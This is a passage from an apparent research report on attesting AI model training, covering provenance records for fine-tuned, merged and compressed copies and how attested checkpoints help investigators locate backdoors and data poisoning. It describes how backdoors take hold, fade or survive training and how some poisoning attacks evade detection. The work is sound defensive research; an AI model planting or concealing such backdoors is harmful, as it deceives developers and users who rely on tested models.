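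Sable has the same gap. Solberg states that the original checkpoint "plays no role" in what the system proves. But Sable's conversion program always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone with the original weights can run it and compare the result with the provider's commitment. The popular compressed copies that Liu and Tsai examined lacked the records needed for such a check.

A fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy has a new hash, so whoever makes it must issue a new statement that names the original, as in level 2 of CoSAI's scheme.

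| Change | What the new statement should record | How a recipient could check it |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning | the original's hash, the added data, the code and settings | replay some of the training steps |
| merging, which combines the weights of several models, often by averaging | the hash of every model used and the exact recipe | repeat the merge, which takes little computing |
| compression | the original's hash, the software and its settings, any calibration data | repeat the compression |

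Suppose a hospital runs a compressed copy of a model made by merging two fine-tuned versions of the same release. The hospital needs five statements: one for the release, one for each fine-tuning, one for the merge and one for the compression. Tan and colleagues note that records of training and fine-tuning are often incomplete or impossible to verify. If half the people who modify models kept usable records, independently of each other, all four changes would have them only about 6% of the time.

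Even a complete chain shows only where a copy came from, and the copy may behave differently from the original. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top token as the original model at 86.3% of positions in a standard test. The developer's safety tests may not apply to the copy, so someone has to repeat them on it.

Backdoors don't pass reliably from one model to the next either. Souly and colleagues saw one fade under further training, while Goldwasser and colleagues designed others to survive it. If testers find a backdoor in a release, the hospital can use a complete chain to learn that its copy descends from that release and needs testing, but not whether the copy still has the backdoor.

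### Searching the records afterwards

Supporters of attestation can accept all of this and still argue that good records make an investigation much shorter. An investigator with only a suspicious set of weights doesn't know what data the developer used or when the behaviour first appeared. If the developer made commitments during the run, the investigator can tell which data and checkpoints to examine.

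In the earlier example of a 90-day run with 4,320 checkpoints, a customer might discover a phrase that makes the released model misbehave. Investigators would try the phrase on the middle checkpoint to see whether the behaviour appeared in the first or second half of the run, then test the middle of that half, and so on. Thirteen tests are enough to find the half-hour in which it appeared. They can then replay that half-hour from the recorded data, and if the replay doesn't lead to the next checkpoint, someone may have swapped the weights.

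If poisoned data caused the behaviour, the date is less informative. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor took hold once the model had seen enough poisoned documents. Many of those documents would therefore come from earlier in the run, and investigators would have to search all the data up to that date for the phrase. Repeated halving is also reliable only if a backdoor stays once it appears, and clean training can weaken it. Testing every hundredth checkpoint first would be safer and would take 43 tests.

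Kept checkpoints also allow experiments. Souly and colleagues could resume training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway point because Pythia's developers had published their code, checkpoints and optimiser states. This let them try many mixtures of poisoned and clean data without doing a full training run for each. An auditor could test a suspect batch of documents in the same way, by resuming training once with the batch and once without it. If the batch turned out to be the cause, the developer could return to a checkpoint saved before training on the batch and continue without it.

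Storage limits how far back an auditor can check. At 16 bits per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping all 4,320 would take about 3.5 petabytes, even without the optimiser states needed to resume training. Keeping one a day would take about 73 terabytes. The developer could still hash the others before deleting them, and investigators could recreate them by replaying up to a day of training, if the run was repeatable.

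An investigation begins when somebody notices a problem. If nobody can detect a backdoor, investigators have no trigger phrase to test. Attacks like Phantom Transfer might also defeat investigators who have the right dataset, because the poisoned examples look harmless. And if poisoned examples were spread through the data from the first day of training, no late checkpoint is clean.

To measure how much the records help, researchers could plant backdoors in some models, leave others clean, and ask teams of investigators to identify the backdoored ones and explain what went wrong. Half the teams would get only the finished weights, and the other half would also get the attested data and checkpoints. The backdoors should range from simple trigger phrases to subtle changes of behaviour, and the people planting them should know which records the investigators will see.

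The records would prove useful if teams that had them found more backdoors than teams that didn't, or found them sooner, without wrongly flagging more clean models. Banerjee and Aarne already recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models, and these could include this comparison. A real incident would provide even more convincing evidence if, for example, a developer traced a fault to a particular batch of data, retrained without it from an earlier checkpoint, and let outsiders confirm that the fault had gone. If the records helped only with backdoors that use simple trigger phrases, developers would do better to spend the money on testing models and monitoring them in use.
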